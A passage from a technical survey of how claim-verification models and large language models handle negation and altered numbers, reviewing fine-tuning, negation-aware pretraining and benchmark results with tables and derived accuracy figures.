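This is weaker evidence than they suggest. The untuned model made more errors on small changes, so it had more room to improve there. As a share of the errors, the improvement was smallest for changes of up to 10 per cent. A detector that caught a fixed share of the untuned model's errors would also gain the most points on small changes. About 70 per cent of the claims in this test were also false before anyone edited them. The paired results for numbers in words are better evidence that the model compares quantities.

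### Spanish claims

The training also helped with Spanish claims. Aarnes and Setty tested the English-trained model on 2,633 of them, of which only 200 were true, and on edited versions of the claims. Overall accuracy rose by one point, from 96.4 to 97.4 per cent, because most of the claims were originally false and both models classified those correctly. On true claims that an edit had made false, accuracy rose from 73.7 to 97.1 per cent, and on those with a minus sign it rose from 35.3 to 100 per cent. Accuracy on edited claims that stayed true hardly changed, going from 79.0 to 79.6 per cent.

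The starting figure of 73.7 is unreliable because the untuned model gave a readable verdict on only 175 of the 717 flipped Spanish claims. On AVeriTeC, a second collection of English claims, the two models did not differ significantly in accuracy on the claims both answered.

### When the number changes in the evidence

These tests all edit the claim, whereas VitaminC, the dataset built from Wikipedia revisions, keeps the claim and changes the evidence. Aarnes and Setty selected revisions that alter a number, which gave 5,227 pairs. In each pair, the same claim is true according to one version of a sentence and false according to the other. Pair accuracy here is the share of claims that a model judges correctly with both versions.

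| Training of Qwen3-8B | VitaminC, accuracy | VitaminC, pair accuracy | QuanTemp, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 84.3 | – |
| Edited QuanTemp claims | 78.4 | 54.5 | 97.5 |
| VitaminC | 98.1 | 96.6 | 80.9 |
| Both | 98.3 | 97.2 | 98.2 |

The model that did so well on edited claims scored 30 points lower than the untuned model in pair accuracy. It wrongly accepted the claim in 31.5 per cent of pairs and wrongly rejected it in 15.0 per cent, while the untuned model's two error rates were almost equal, at 8.4 and 8.8 per cent. In one case the tuned model took earnings of $24.9 million as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". Aarnes and Setty conclude that it checks whether two quantities are close instead of whether the stated inequality holds.

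VitaminC contains many such inequalities. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* explains that annotators were instructed to avoid copying exact values, so they wrote "more than z" instead.

The edits may have taught the model to check how close two numbers are. In the table of edits above, "over 30 million filed" becomes "over 10–15 million filed", with the label "false". But if more than 30 million people filed, then more than 15 million did. The new claim is misleadingly low but literally true, so a model can learn its label only by treating "over" as "roughly equal to". Akhtar and colleagues' taxonomy had an edit that would have worked against this, which changed "after the year 2000" to "after the year 1995" and kept the label "true". Aarnes and Setty did not include it among the six edits they used.

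These edits can't be the only cause, because Aly and Vlachos found a similar weakness in a model that had not trained on them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 64 claims about Wikipedia tables, then edited the numbers in claims it had correctly accepted. If the true number was 12, "at most 15" kept the claim true and "at most 10" made it false. The model accepted 37.8 per cent of claims with a correct bound and 32.9 per cent with a wrong one, so it barely distinguished them. When they added 1 to the original number, it still accepted 63.4 per cent of the claims.

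Their own system, TabVer, compares numbers using explicit rules about which values each one covers. It accepted 49.1 per cent of the correct bounds and 31.8 per cent of the wrong ones. This is a clearer separation, but it is still far from reliable.

Aarnes and Setty tried to improve their model by changing the prompt. One prompt stated that a claim with a bound holds only if the number in the evidence satisfies the comparison, and this raised pair accuracy from 54.5 to 69.2 per cent. Another instructed the model to extract and compare the quantities step by step, and pair accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent. The model returned only a verdict, as it had in training, without the steps.

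The comparison with the untuned model is not entirely even. VitaminC's evidence is a single sentence, with a median of 26 words, while the QuanTemp articles have a median of 535. The untuned model also had the advantage of writing out its reasoning. But the model trained on VitaminC gave verdicts without reasoning too, and it reached 96.6 per cent pair accuracy, so the network can apply an inequality without writing out its reasoning.

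The model trained on VitaminC alone had the opposite weakness, scoring 80.9 per cent on QuanTemp but only 57.9 per cent on the masked claims. Robustness to changes in the claim therefore appears to be a separate skill from robustness to changes in the evidence, at least with this training data. One model can learn both, since Qwen3-8B trained on the two datasets together did slightly better on each than the model trained on that dataset alone. It wrongly accepted the claim in only 1.7 per cent of the VitaminC pairs.

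## Teaching encoders negation before they learn to check claims

Training a verifier on flipped claims and edited numbers requires labelled examples, which someone has to write or generate. Another approach trains the encoder on negation first, often with ordinary text, and teaches it to check claims later. Most researchers who do this test their encoders on question answering, inference or retrieval, so it is less certain how much the method would help a verifier.

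### Why pre-training gives a weak signal

An encoder learns what words mean from the words around them, so it gives similar vectors to texts that occur in similar contexts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes encoders insensitive to negation. For example, "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" fit into similar contexts.

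*What BERT is not* (2019) tested the effect by having BERT fill in the missing word in sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". BERT gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negative ones. The word "robin" makes "bird" likely in both, and people seldom write that a robin is not a tree, so the training text does little to correct the error.

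Newer encoders have a similar problem. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine recent encoders placed the negation closer to the original, and the ninth placed the two equally close. Over a larger set of sentences, the encoders scored negations as about as similar to the originals as sentences that people had rated "roughly equivalent".

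A high similarity does not mean that the vector has lost the negation. Cao measured how much each dimension k of the vectors contributes to placing paraphrases closer than negations, averaged this over many examples to get v_k, and gave the dimension the weight

w_k = e^(a·v_k) / Σ_i e^(a·v_i)

where a controls how strongly the weights favour negation. This made the similarities more sensitive to negation without any change to the encoder, so the information must already have been there. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found much the same in encoders that match text with images, where "not" shifts the text vector in a fairly consistent direction. A verifier's classifier could learn to use such dimensions too, if the training data rewarded it.

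Models gain very little on common inference datasets by learning negation. *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2020) counted negations in three of these datasets and examined 100 negated examples from each to see how often removing the negation would leave the label unchanged.

| Dataset | Sentences with a negation | Negations that don't affect the label |
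|---|---|---|
| RTE | 7.2% | 76% |
| SNLI | 1.2% | 48% |
| MNLI | 22.6% | 52% |

Between 23 and 30 per cent of sentences in reviews, conversations and books contain a negation, so MNLI is not short of them. But in MNLI, as in the other two datasets, a model can ignore many of the negations and still predict the right label. Where negation does predict the label, the model may be using it as a shortcut. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4 per cent of SNLI examples with a negation are contradictions, compared with a third by chance.

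*An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) found a similar pattern in datasets for other tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, RoBERTa's macro F1 was 62 when the negation didn't affect the answer and 47 when it did.

### Predicting the polarity of the next sentence

In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) tried to supply the missing signal with two tasks that use pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences and need no human labels.

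| Task | First sentence | Second sentence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity prediction | The computer screen stayed blank. | (hidden) | The next sentence has a negation |
| Next-sentence prediction | The computer screen stayed blank. | It didn't display any images. | Follows |
| Next-sentence prediction | The computer screen stayed blank. | It displayed some images. | Does not follow |

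BERT's original pre-training also included next-sentence prediction, but the wrong sentences were random, so a model could often reject them by topic. Here, the wrong sentence has the same topic but differs in polarity.

Rezaei and Blanco tried using Llama 2 and GPT-4 to reverse the polarity of the sentences, but the models kept making other changes that preserved the meaning. So the researchers wrote rules that add or remove "not", "n't" or "never" at the main verb and adjust the grammar. The rules reversed the polarity correctly in 96 of the 100 sentences they checked. The researchers then trained BERT and RoBERTa on up to a million pairs before training each encoder on the final task as usual.

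Their main test was CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions and answers about Wikipedia passages that contain negations. Each passage has three edited versions: one rewords the negation, one changes what it covers and one removes it. Group consistency is the share of groups in which a model answers the question correctly for all four versions of the passage. It is similar to pair accuracy but stricter. The table shows accuracy followed by group consistency, in per cent.

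| Encoder | No extra training | Polarity prediction | Next-sentence prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4 / 3.4 | 47.2 / 2.7 | 47.8 / 3.6 | 47.8 / 2.9 |
| BERT-large | 48.5 / 3.6 | 51.8 / 8.4 | 51.9 / 11.1 | 50.3 / 4.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2 / 2.4 | 56.1 / 16.9 | 57.3 / 17.6 | 56.7 / 15.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.9 / 29.6 | 67.3 / 33.5 | 68.0 / 34.0 | 68.3 / 34.8 |

Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 9.1 points. The largest gain came from next-sentence prediction, while polarity prediction alone added 1.8 to 7.9 points. This order makes sense because polarity prediction hides the sentence whose negation the encoder has to predict. The encoder can learn which situations lead writers to deny something, but its input contains "not" only if the first sentence does. Even the best encoder answered all four versions correctly in only about a third of the groups.

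Next-sentence prediction worked best when the rules both added and removed negations. RoBERTa-base reached 57.3 per cent with both kinds of edit, but only 49.8 with added negations alone and 49.5 with removed negations alone. This may be because, if every wrong sentence has gained a "not", the encoder can reject any sentence that contains one without considering the sentence before it. The flipped Snopes claims had a similar flaw, since most of the negated ones were true.

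### Results on the other eight benchmarks

Three of the other benchmarks are negated versions of RTE, SNLI and MNLI that Hossain and colleagues made in 2020. They added "not" to the first sentence of each pair, the second or both, and labelled the new pairs by hand. After training on next-sentence prediction, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 53.4 to 78.9 per cent on negated RTE, but only from 50.0 to 52.7 on negated SNLI and from 67.5 to 67.7 on negated MNLI.

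The large gain on RTE is uneven. Accuracy rose by 50 points when only the second sentence had a negation and by 23 when only the first did, but by only 3 when both did. BERT may have learned that two sentences don't go together when only one is negated, which is what the next-sentence task teaches. That rule would often be right for a flipped claim with affirmative evidence. It would fail when evidence without a negation supports a negated claim, as "The Giants were his only team" supports the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers.

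The gains on SNLI and MNLI may be small because those datasets have more than 400,000 examples each, compared with 5,767 in RTE. An earlier method, BERTNOT, trained BERT to give low probabilities to words that would make a negated sentence false. It also helped clearly on RTE and only slightly on SNLI and MNLI. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) suggests that training on so many examples made BERT forget what it had learned about negation. If so, more of the benefit might remain after training on the few thousand Snopes claims than after training on the much larger FEVER.

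RoBERTa-large, which Wu and colleagues used as a verifier, gained less. Next-sentence prediction raised its accuracy by 2.5 points on negated RTE and 0.5 on negated SNLI, and left it unchanged on negated MNLI. Polarity prediction lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points on negated RTE and 2.4 on negated SNLI.

Three more benchmarks test whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) and what a pronoun refers to (WSC). On QNLI examples in which the negation matters, training on either task raised RoBERTa-large's macro F1 from 78 to 95. But the percentages that Hossain and colleagues published in 2022 imply that there are only about 20 such examples, so a few answers account for the whole gain. In WiC and WSC, negation never affects the answer.

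The last two benchmarks ask the encoder to fill in a missing fact, in an ordinary sentence or a negated one. All the trained encoders repeated the original fact less often in negated sentences, but Rezaei and Blanco note that random answers would also pass that test. Most encoders still completed the ordinary sentences about as well as before, but RoBERTa-large's score on one collection of facts fell from 15.5 to 3.7 per cent after it was trained on both tasks together.

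None of the nine benchmarks involves claim verification. CondaQA comes closest to a test with flipped and paraphrased claims, but its edits change the passage, which corresponds to the evidence.

### Prefixes such as "un-" compared with "not"

Rezaei and Blanco's rules cover only three forms of negation. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) repeated polarity prediction with 214 negation cues. Of these, 167 are affixal, meaning that a prefix or suffix carries the negation, as in "uncomfortable" or "careless". Another 36 are single words such as "not" and "forbid", and 11 are phrases such as "no longer". Their dataset, NegCue, has over 1.8 million examples, divided equally among these three types of cue.

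They also trained the models on ordinary next-sentence prediction, using sentences without negation, to check whether extra training of any kind would help. The table shows accuracy on CondaQA. BERT and RoBERTa also trained on CondaQA, while the two small Llama 3.2 models answered from instructions alone.

| Extra training | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
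| None | 46.8 | 54.1 | 48.6 | 58.9 |
| Next sentence, no negation | 46.0 | 63.9 | 32.3 | 51.8 |
| Polarity, affixal | 50.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 | 59.6 |
| Polarity, single words | 48.3 | 65.2 | 48.8 | 59.1 |
| Polarity, phrases | 48.9 | 65.4 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Polarity, all types | 48.6 | 65.3 | 48.8 | 59.3 |

Training on affixal negation gave the best result for every model. It raised RoBERTa's score by 13.9 points, but training without any negation raised it by 9.8, to 63.9 per cent. RoBERTa's starting score is also suspiciously low, since Rezaei and Blanco got 64.9 per cent from the same encoder with no extra training. Measured from either 63.9 or 64.9, affixal training added three or four points, about as much as it did for BERT.

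Tan and Blanco offer two explanations for the advantage of affixal negation. Models already do better on single-word negations, so they have less to learn from those examples. The affixal examples are also more varied. "Not" accounts for 42 per cent of the single-word examples, whereas the most common affixal word, "unable", makes up only 10 per cent of the affixal ones.

To separate the two, they retrained the models on six words or phrases of each type, with the same number of examples for each. The affixal group still scored highest on CondaQA, but RoBERTa's lead over single words shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3. BERT's lead grew from 1.8 points to 3.6, mainly because it now did worse with single-word training than with no extra training. Variety therefore seems to explain most of the advantage for RoBERTa but not for BERT.

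The ranking also changes with the task. On NevIR, a retrieval test, training on affixal negation worked best for both encoders. On ScoNe-NLI, an inference test, it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.4 to 61.7 per cent, while training on phrases left it about the same.

This kind of training achieves little on another inference test, NMoNLI, when the final task doesn't reward attention to negation. In NMoNLI, negation reverses which sentence implies the other. Owning a poodle implies owning a dog, for example, but *not* owning a dog implies not owning a poodle. After training on SNLI, RoBERTa-large was right only 6 per cent of the time, roughly what one would expect if it ignored "not". With affixal training beforehand, accuracy rose to 14 per cent, and with training on phrases beforehand, it rose to 21.5 per cent. But when Tan and Blanco trained encoders directly on the NMoNLI and ScoNe-NLI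 training sets, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent on several of the test sets. *ScoNe* (2023) also reports that BERT fails on NMoNLI after ordinary inference training and succeeds after training on similar examples.

Affixal negation could matter for claim checking because "unable to" is one of the phrases that predict false claims in FEVER. But Tan and Blanco tested only question answering, retrieval and inference, so there is no evidence yet that learning from "unable" helps a verifier handle "not".

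### Pushing negated sentences away

Truong and colleagues changed the vectors more directly. They took about 50,000 sentences and had GPT-3.5 negate each in four ways: with "not", with a word such as "no" or "nobody", with an affix, and with an opposite such as "grounded" for "flying". GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions of each sentence, making it less certain by, for example, adding "reportedly". Discarding rewrites that had changed too much left 31,000 sentences. Combining each sentence with each of its negations and each of its hedged versions gave 248,000 triples.

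They used these to train MPNet, a BERT-type encoder, with a contrastive loss of the same basic form as Wu and colleagues'. The loss pushes the original sentence away from its negations, but pulls it towards a hedged version instead of a paraphrase. It uses no verdicts or evidence.

NevIR has pairs of queries and documents that differ in a negation, and a model must rank the documents correctly for both queries. Random ranking would succeed 25 per cent of the time. MPNet scored 8.1 per cent, probably because it often ranked the same document first for both queries. After the training, it scored 40.6 per cent. Another MPNet, trained on about 80,000 pairs that included rule-based negations from Anschütz and colleagues, scored 18.1 per cent. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of their negations.

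The new weights lowered the average score on ordinary retrieval from 43.1 to 35.8. A claim and its negation need the same evidence, so an encoder that pushes them apart may help a fact-checking system reach a verdict but make its search for evidence worse. Cao avoids this conflict by using the new weights only for tasks that depend on negation. A fact-checking system could likewise use separate encoders for search and verdict.

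The hedged examples are another risk for a verifier. Truong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 expressions such as "doubtful", "impossible" and "not convincing", so the training could pull "It is doubtful that McCain opposes repeal" towards "McCain opposes repeal", although the two claims may deserve different verdicts. Leaving out the hedged sentences raised the average on four negation benchmarks from 54.2 to 55.6, but lowered the NevIR score to 35.7 and damaged ordinary retrieval more. Truong and colleagues tested retrieval, sentence similarity and general language tasks, but not whether the new vectors improve verdicts on claims.

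### Training for agreement across rewordings

A verifier also has to keep its verdict when only the wording changes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning*, train for this with a method called CPIL. Their factuality detectors are verifiers, since they judge whether a document supports a claim. CPIL is the only method here with results on claim verification.

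CPIL translates each document and claim into French, Spanish or Chinese and back into English. It treats two versions of the same example as a positive pair, and two claims about the same document with opposite labels as a negative pair. In the first stage, it trains the encoder DeBERTa to minimise the average of

max(0, s(r⁻) − s(r⁺) + 1.5)

where s(r⁺) and s(r⁻) are the cosine similarities within a positive and a negative pair. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 1.4. It reaches zero only when the positive pair is at least 1.5 more similar than the negative one, for example at 0.9 and −0.6. A second stage trains the encoder and a classifier on the original labels.

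Chen and colleagues used only about 330 or 500 labelled examples, which is 2 or 3 per cent of a pool of 16,700. They tested the detectors on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 tasks that includes claim verification, summaries and answers to questions. The table shows the average F1 with 2 per cent of the labels.

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Labels only, no first stage | 76.8 |
| Back-translations as extra labelled examples | 77.3 |
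| CPIL with random negative pairs | 76.2 |
| CPIL with French only | 74.1 |
| CPIL with Spanish only | 78.0 |
| CPIL with Chinese only | 73.1 |
| Full CPIL | 81.0 |

The first stage's benefit for claim verification is inconsistent. Adding it raised F1 from 83.0 to 90.0 on ClaimVerify and from 60.5 to 65.6 on FactCheck, but lowered it from 68.5 to 56.4 on WiCE, whose claims come from Wikipedia.

This training could also teach a detector to ignore negation if a translation loses or adds a "not", because CPIL would then treat a claim and its negation as a positive pair. Chen and colleagues kept every translation without checking it, and they acknowledge that small changes to negation, numbers or names may alter the label. Translation errors might be one reason why using French or Chinese alone did worse than skipping the first stage, though a single language also provides fewer pairs.

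The negative pairs should counteract this, since they push apart claims that the same document supports and does not support. The low score with random negative pairs suggests that they are essential. But CPIL also discards some of the most useful ones. It calculates the similarity that 90 per cent of the sampled positive pairs exceed and removes all negative pairs at or above that value, treating them as possible labelling errors. A claim and its negation, each combined with the same long document, differ by a word or two. If the encoder gives them nearly identical vectors, it may never train on the pair. CPIL recalculates the limit before each round of training, so the pair could return later, but only if other examples have moved the two claims apart.

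Chen and colleagues did not test negated claims, so it is unknown whether the first stage makes detectors more or less sensitive to "not". Comparing pair accuracy on claims and their negations, with and without that stage, would show its effect. If the stage reduced sensitivity, one could simply add negated claims with checked labels and exempt them from the similarity limit.

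## Large language models judging negated claims

Most verifiers built on BERT or RoBERTa learned to check claims from one labelled dataset and picked up its shortcuts. A large language model can do the task without such training, from a prompt containing instructions, the evidence and the claim. It may have seen FEVER during pretraining, but nobody has trained it specifically to reproduce FEVER's labels. Large language models still misjudge negated claims, though some do so much less than others. Given clear evidence, the best open models of 2024 judged about 90 per cent of negated FEVER claims correctly, while some small models called almost every negated statement false.

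### Ignoring "not" or leaning towards "false"

A model can misjudge negated claims because it ignores "not" or because it answers "false" too often, either for all claims or only for negated ones. Both errors lower accuracy, but on different claims.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, separate the two errors with a pair of measures. Adapted to claim checking, with T and F for accuracy on true and false claims and T′ and F′ for accuracy on their negations, the measures are:

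lean = (T + F′)/2 − (T′ + F)/2

loss = (T + F)/2 − (T′ + F′)/2

The lean compares claims that should be labeled "true" with claims that should be labeled "false", so it is negative if a model labels too many claims "false". The loss compares claims without a negation to claims with one. The table shows both, in percentage points, for four imaginary models.

| Model | T | T′ | F | F′ | Lean | Loss |
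|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores negation | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always says "false" | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Says "false" to every negated claim | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −50 | 50 |

Studies that report only accuracy before and after negation reveal the loss but not the lean.

### FEVER and SNLI claims in four languages

In *Negation*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) built two datasets of claims paired with their negations, NoFEVER-ML and NoSNLI-ML. They started from FEVER and SNLI, whose evidence consists of photo captions, and left out examples where the evidence neither supported nor contradicted the claim. They used Anschütz and colleagues' program to negate the main verb and corrected the results by hand. In one example, *Quay* premiered in New York according to the evidence, so "Quay premiered in LA"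 is false and "Quay didn't premiere in LA" is true. NoFEVER-ML has 2,600 pairs and NoSNLI-ML has 6,261, each in English and in machine translations into Czech, German and Ukrainian.

One study tested nine open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 123 billion parameters. The models could answer only "True" or "False", without writing out reasoning. Averaged over the languages, negation lowered accuracy on FEVER by 28.0 per cent (about 24 percentage points) for Qwen 1.5B and by 1.7 per cent (about 1.5 points) for Llama 70B. On SNLI, even the three largest models lost between 8.0 and 15.1 per cent (about 7 to 14 points).

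Vrabcová and colleagues also report negation sensitivity, the share of pairs in which a model gives the claim and its negation opposite verdicts. On English FEVER, this rises from 64.8 per cent for Qwen 1.5B to 94.8 for Llama 70B. This includes pairs in which both verdicts are wrong, but the published figures are enough to calculate pair accuracy. If a and b are the accuracies without and with negation, and s is the sensitivity, then

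pair accuracy = (a + b + s − 1)/2

For Llama 70B on FEVER, this is (0.912 + 0.900 + 0.948 − 1)/2, or 0.88. The table shows the English results as percentages.

| Model | FEVER, original | FEVER, negated | FEVER, pair accuracy | SNLI, original | SNLI, negated | SNLI, pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 89.9 | 64.8 | 59.7 | 97.0 | 64.2 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3B | 86.8 | 76.2 | 68.3 | 91.4 | 84.4 | 78.5 |
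| Qwen 7B | 90.5 | 85.8 | 82.9 | 96.1 | 79.9 | 76.7 |
| Llama 8B | 91.3 | 84.6 | 82.3 | 96.4 | 88.1 | 85.7 |
| Mistral 12B | 91.2 | 83.4 | 81.2 | 94.8 | 89.9 | 85.9 |
| Mistral 22B | 90.8 | 87.5 | 84.9 | 91.3 | 69.2 | 63.6 |
| Llama 70B | 91.2 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 97.2 | 92.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen 72B | 91.5 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 96.8 | 83.2 | 80.5 |
| Mistral 123B | 90.8 | 89.4 | 85.8 | 95.2 | 84.6 | 80.2 |

On FEVER, Llama 70B gave a claim and its negation the same verdict in 5 per cent of pairs, compared with 35 per cent for Qwen 1.5B. Llama got both verdicts wrong in another 7 per cent, so more than half of its failed pairs come from misjudged evidence or faulty labels rather than from missing the negation.

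The formula also shows that the German columns for FEVER and SNLI were probably swapped by mistake. Mistral 22B's accuracies of 88.5 and 84.7 per cent on German FEVER mean it got both claims right in at least 73 per cent of pairs, but its published sensitivity is 63.8.

Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that negation hurts performance more on SNLI than on FEVER because SNLI's captions are short and leave much unsaid, while FEVER's evidence states the relevant facts. SNLI's labels may also contribute. For example, if the caption describes a man playing a guitar and the claim is "A woman is asleep", SNLI's annotators might call this a contradiction because they assume both sentences describe the same scene. The negation, "A woman isn't asleep", then gets the label "true". But the caption mentions no woman, so a model could reasonably reject both the claim and its negation.

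Qwen scored high on the original SNLI claims but not on the translations or the negated claims, so Vrabcová and colleagues suspect that its training data included the SNLI test set.

The published scores do not reveal how much of Qwen 1.5B's loss comes from ignoring "not" and how much from calling negated claims false.

### The dispute over model size

An earlier paper, *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks and found that larger models did the same as smaller ones or worse. Vrabcová and colleagues found instead that larger models tended to be more robust to negation. The rank correlation between size and robustness was 0.87 over all their data, where 1 would mean that every larger model was more robust than every smaller one.

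The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 2023 paper found that training models to follow instructions did help, and all nine of the newer models had that training. Size may help only once a model can follow the instructions. The correlation also depends heavily on the dataset. It was 0.88 on English FEVER but only 0.25 on English SNLI, where Mistral 22B did far worse than Mistral 12B. With three models in each of three families, the effect of size is also hard to separate from differences in training.

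### Small models that call negated text a hallucination

A hallucination detector judges whether generated text conflicts with given information or known facts, which is close to claim checking. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) built NegHalu, which contains 1,950 texts with negated versions. They had GPT-4o insert one "not" into each text to reverse its label. They kept a pair only if three further runs of GPT-4o all approved it, which removed more than two thirds of the candidates. Finally, they checked the remaining pairs by hand.

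The largest part of NegHalu is 1,200 pairs from HaluEval, a collection of answers, dialogue replies and summaries. These pairs have equal numbers of true and false texts. Seo and colleagues gave four small models two worked examples in the prompt. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts of correct answers.

| Model | All originals | All negated texts | Negated, now false | Negated, now true |
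|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 52.4 | 48.5 | 84.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 73.6 | 50.7 | 70.3 | 31.0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 63.0 | 51.4 | 96.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 58.3 | 42.0 | 77.8 | 6.2 |

Mistral recognised 96 per cent of the false negated texts but only 6.5 per cent of the true ones. Ignoring "not" can't explain this. If Mistral had just repeated its verdicts on the original texts, it must have rejected 96 per cent of the true originals, and its accuracy on the originals could not have exceeded 52 per cent. Its accuracy was higher than that, so it must have changed many of its verdicts, mostly to "hallucinated".

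Seo and colleagues report 21.0 per cent more hallucination judgments and 74.8 per cent fewer judgments that the text is faithful on HaluEval after negation. Both figures count only correct answers. The counts after negation match the accuracies published in the same paper, but the counts before negation do not, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

Part of the effect could arise because models reject negated sentences that don't answer the question. For example, "She was not born in Paris" may be true, but it doesn't say where a singer was born. However, the same shift occurs on 462 sentences from generated biographies, which weren't written to answer questions. Llama 3 called 36 per cent of the original sentences hallucinated and 89 per cent of the negated ones, and for Mistral the share rose from 25 to 62 per cent, although half of the sentences in each version were false.

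Accuracy on the negated HaluEval texts remained between 46 and 54 per cent when the models were given two or four worked examples and asked to reason before answering. Seo and colleagues tested no models with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Negation compared with added detail

*AdvERSEM* (Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein, 2025) compared the effects of negation and other edits on groundedness judges, which are models that decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. GPT-4o converted each claim into a graph of its meaning, changed one part of the graph and turned the result back into a sentence. For example, it could attach a source such as "according to industry insiders", which should leave the label unchanged, or insert "not", which should reverse the label.

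The automatic labels were unreliable for reversed claims. Human checkers agreed with only 13 of 33 of these labels, compared with 23 of 24 for claims whose label should stay the same. Dhole and colleagues therefore made a smaller test from 20 FEVER 2.0 claims and corrected about 200 edited versions by hand. The table shows the percentage accuracy on this test of models without extra training. It combines three kinds of added detail (topics, sources and smaller related events) and two kinds of negation with adverbs such as "hardly" or "definitely not".

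| Model | Added detail | "Not" added or removed | Negation with an adverb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 81 | 55 | 51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 65 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | 85 | 63 |

Three of the four models did much worse when "not" was added or removed than when the claim gained a detail. But that column covers only 20 claims, so GPT-4o's 65 per cent means 13 correct verdicts, and a few different answers could change the ranking. Some errors on added detail may also be defensible, because the evidence might not mention industry insiders.

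Training GPT-4o-mini on ordinary FEVER 2.0 claims raised its score on the 20 claims from 13 to 16, and including edited claims in the training raised it to 18. Dhole and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for supported and refuted claims, so their results show a loss under negation but not which kind of error causes it.

### Rejecting true statements

A bias towards rejection is easiest to recognise when a model does well on negated false statements and badly on true ones. Catalán Gris and Gerdes (2026), in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, found this pattern with GPT-5.2. They took 235 statements from articles on syntax and treated them as true. They made two false versions of each, one by adding a simple negation and the other by changing the content without using "not". For example, one statement was that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian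 language, take an absolutive subject. Its false versions were that they do not and that they take an ergative subject. GPT-5.2 judged each statement on its own, without evidence.

The model accepted 51.5 per cent of the true statements and rejected 89.0 per cent of the simple negations and 92.3 per cent of the other false versions. If it had ignored "not", it would have rejected about 48.5 per cent of the simple negations, the same rate as for the original statements. It must have rejected both the statement and its negation in at least 37.5 per cent of pairs. Rejecting both can be consistent. If some intransitive verbs in a language take an absolutive subject and others don't, "all do" and "they do not" are both false.

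Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute the bias to caution more than to lack of knowledge. When they asked GPT-5.2 whether a true statement or its simple negation was more accurate, it chose correctly about 75 per cent of the time. But lack of knowledge would produce much the same result. Suppose a model could identify the true statement in only half of the pairs. If it labelled statements from the other half false when judging them singly, and picked at random when comparing them, it would accept 50 per cent of the true statements and choose correctly in 75 per cent of the comparisons.

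*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, by Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), supports this second explanation. They asked GPT-4o and three smaller models the same questions in a yes-or-no format and as a choice between two statements. The models favoured the negative answer more in the yes-or-no format, and the bias was strongest on questions they lacked the knowledge to answer. Supplying relevant text or allowing "I don't know" generally reduced the bias, while asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it.

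A verifier that receives good evidence should therefore be less prone to this bias than GPT-5.2 was on syntax. It may still show some of the bias, since GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned somewhat towards "false" in Aarnes and Setty's tests even when they were given evidence.

The wording of the prompt can also matter. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" in English, whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Changing the question from "Is this claim true?" to "Is this claim false?" could therefore shift such a model from favouring rejection to favouring acceptance. A bias towards "no" can't explain the NegHalu results, because those models had to answer "yes" to call a text hallucinated.

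### Models released in 2026

Published tests of 2026 models cover related tasks, but none appears to give the models claims, negations and evidence together. The closest is by Hasan and colleagues, who asked 29 models whether a conclusion follows from one or two short premises about probability. For example, "Savir is probably going to be at the party" implies that he might be there, but not that he certainly will be. For the negated version, they changed questions such as "Is it true that ...?" to "Is it false that ...?". They turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could. The table uses the measures defined above, with valid conclusions in place of true claims and "yes" in place of "true".

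| Model | T | T′ | F | F′ | Lean | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 24.8 | −25 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 49.1 | +10 | 26 |
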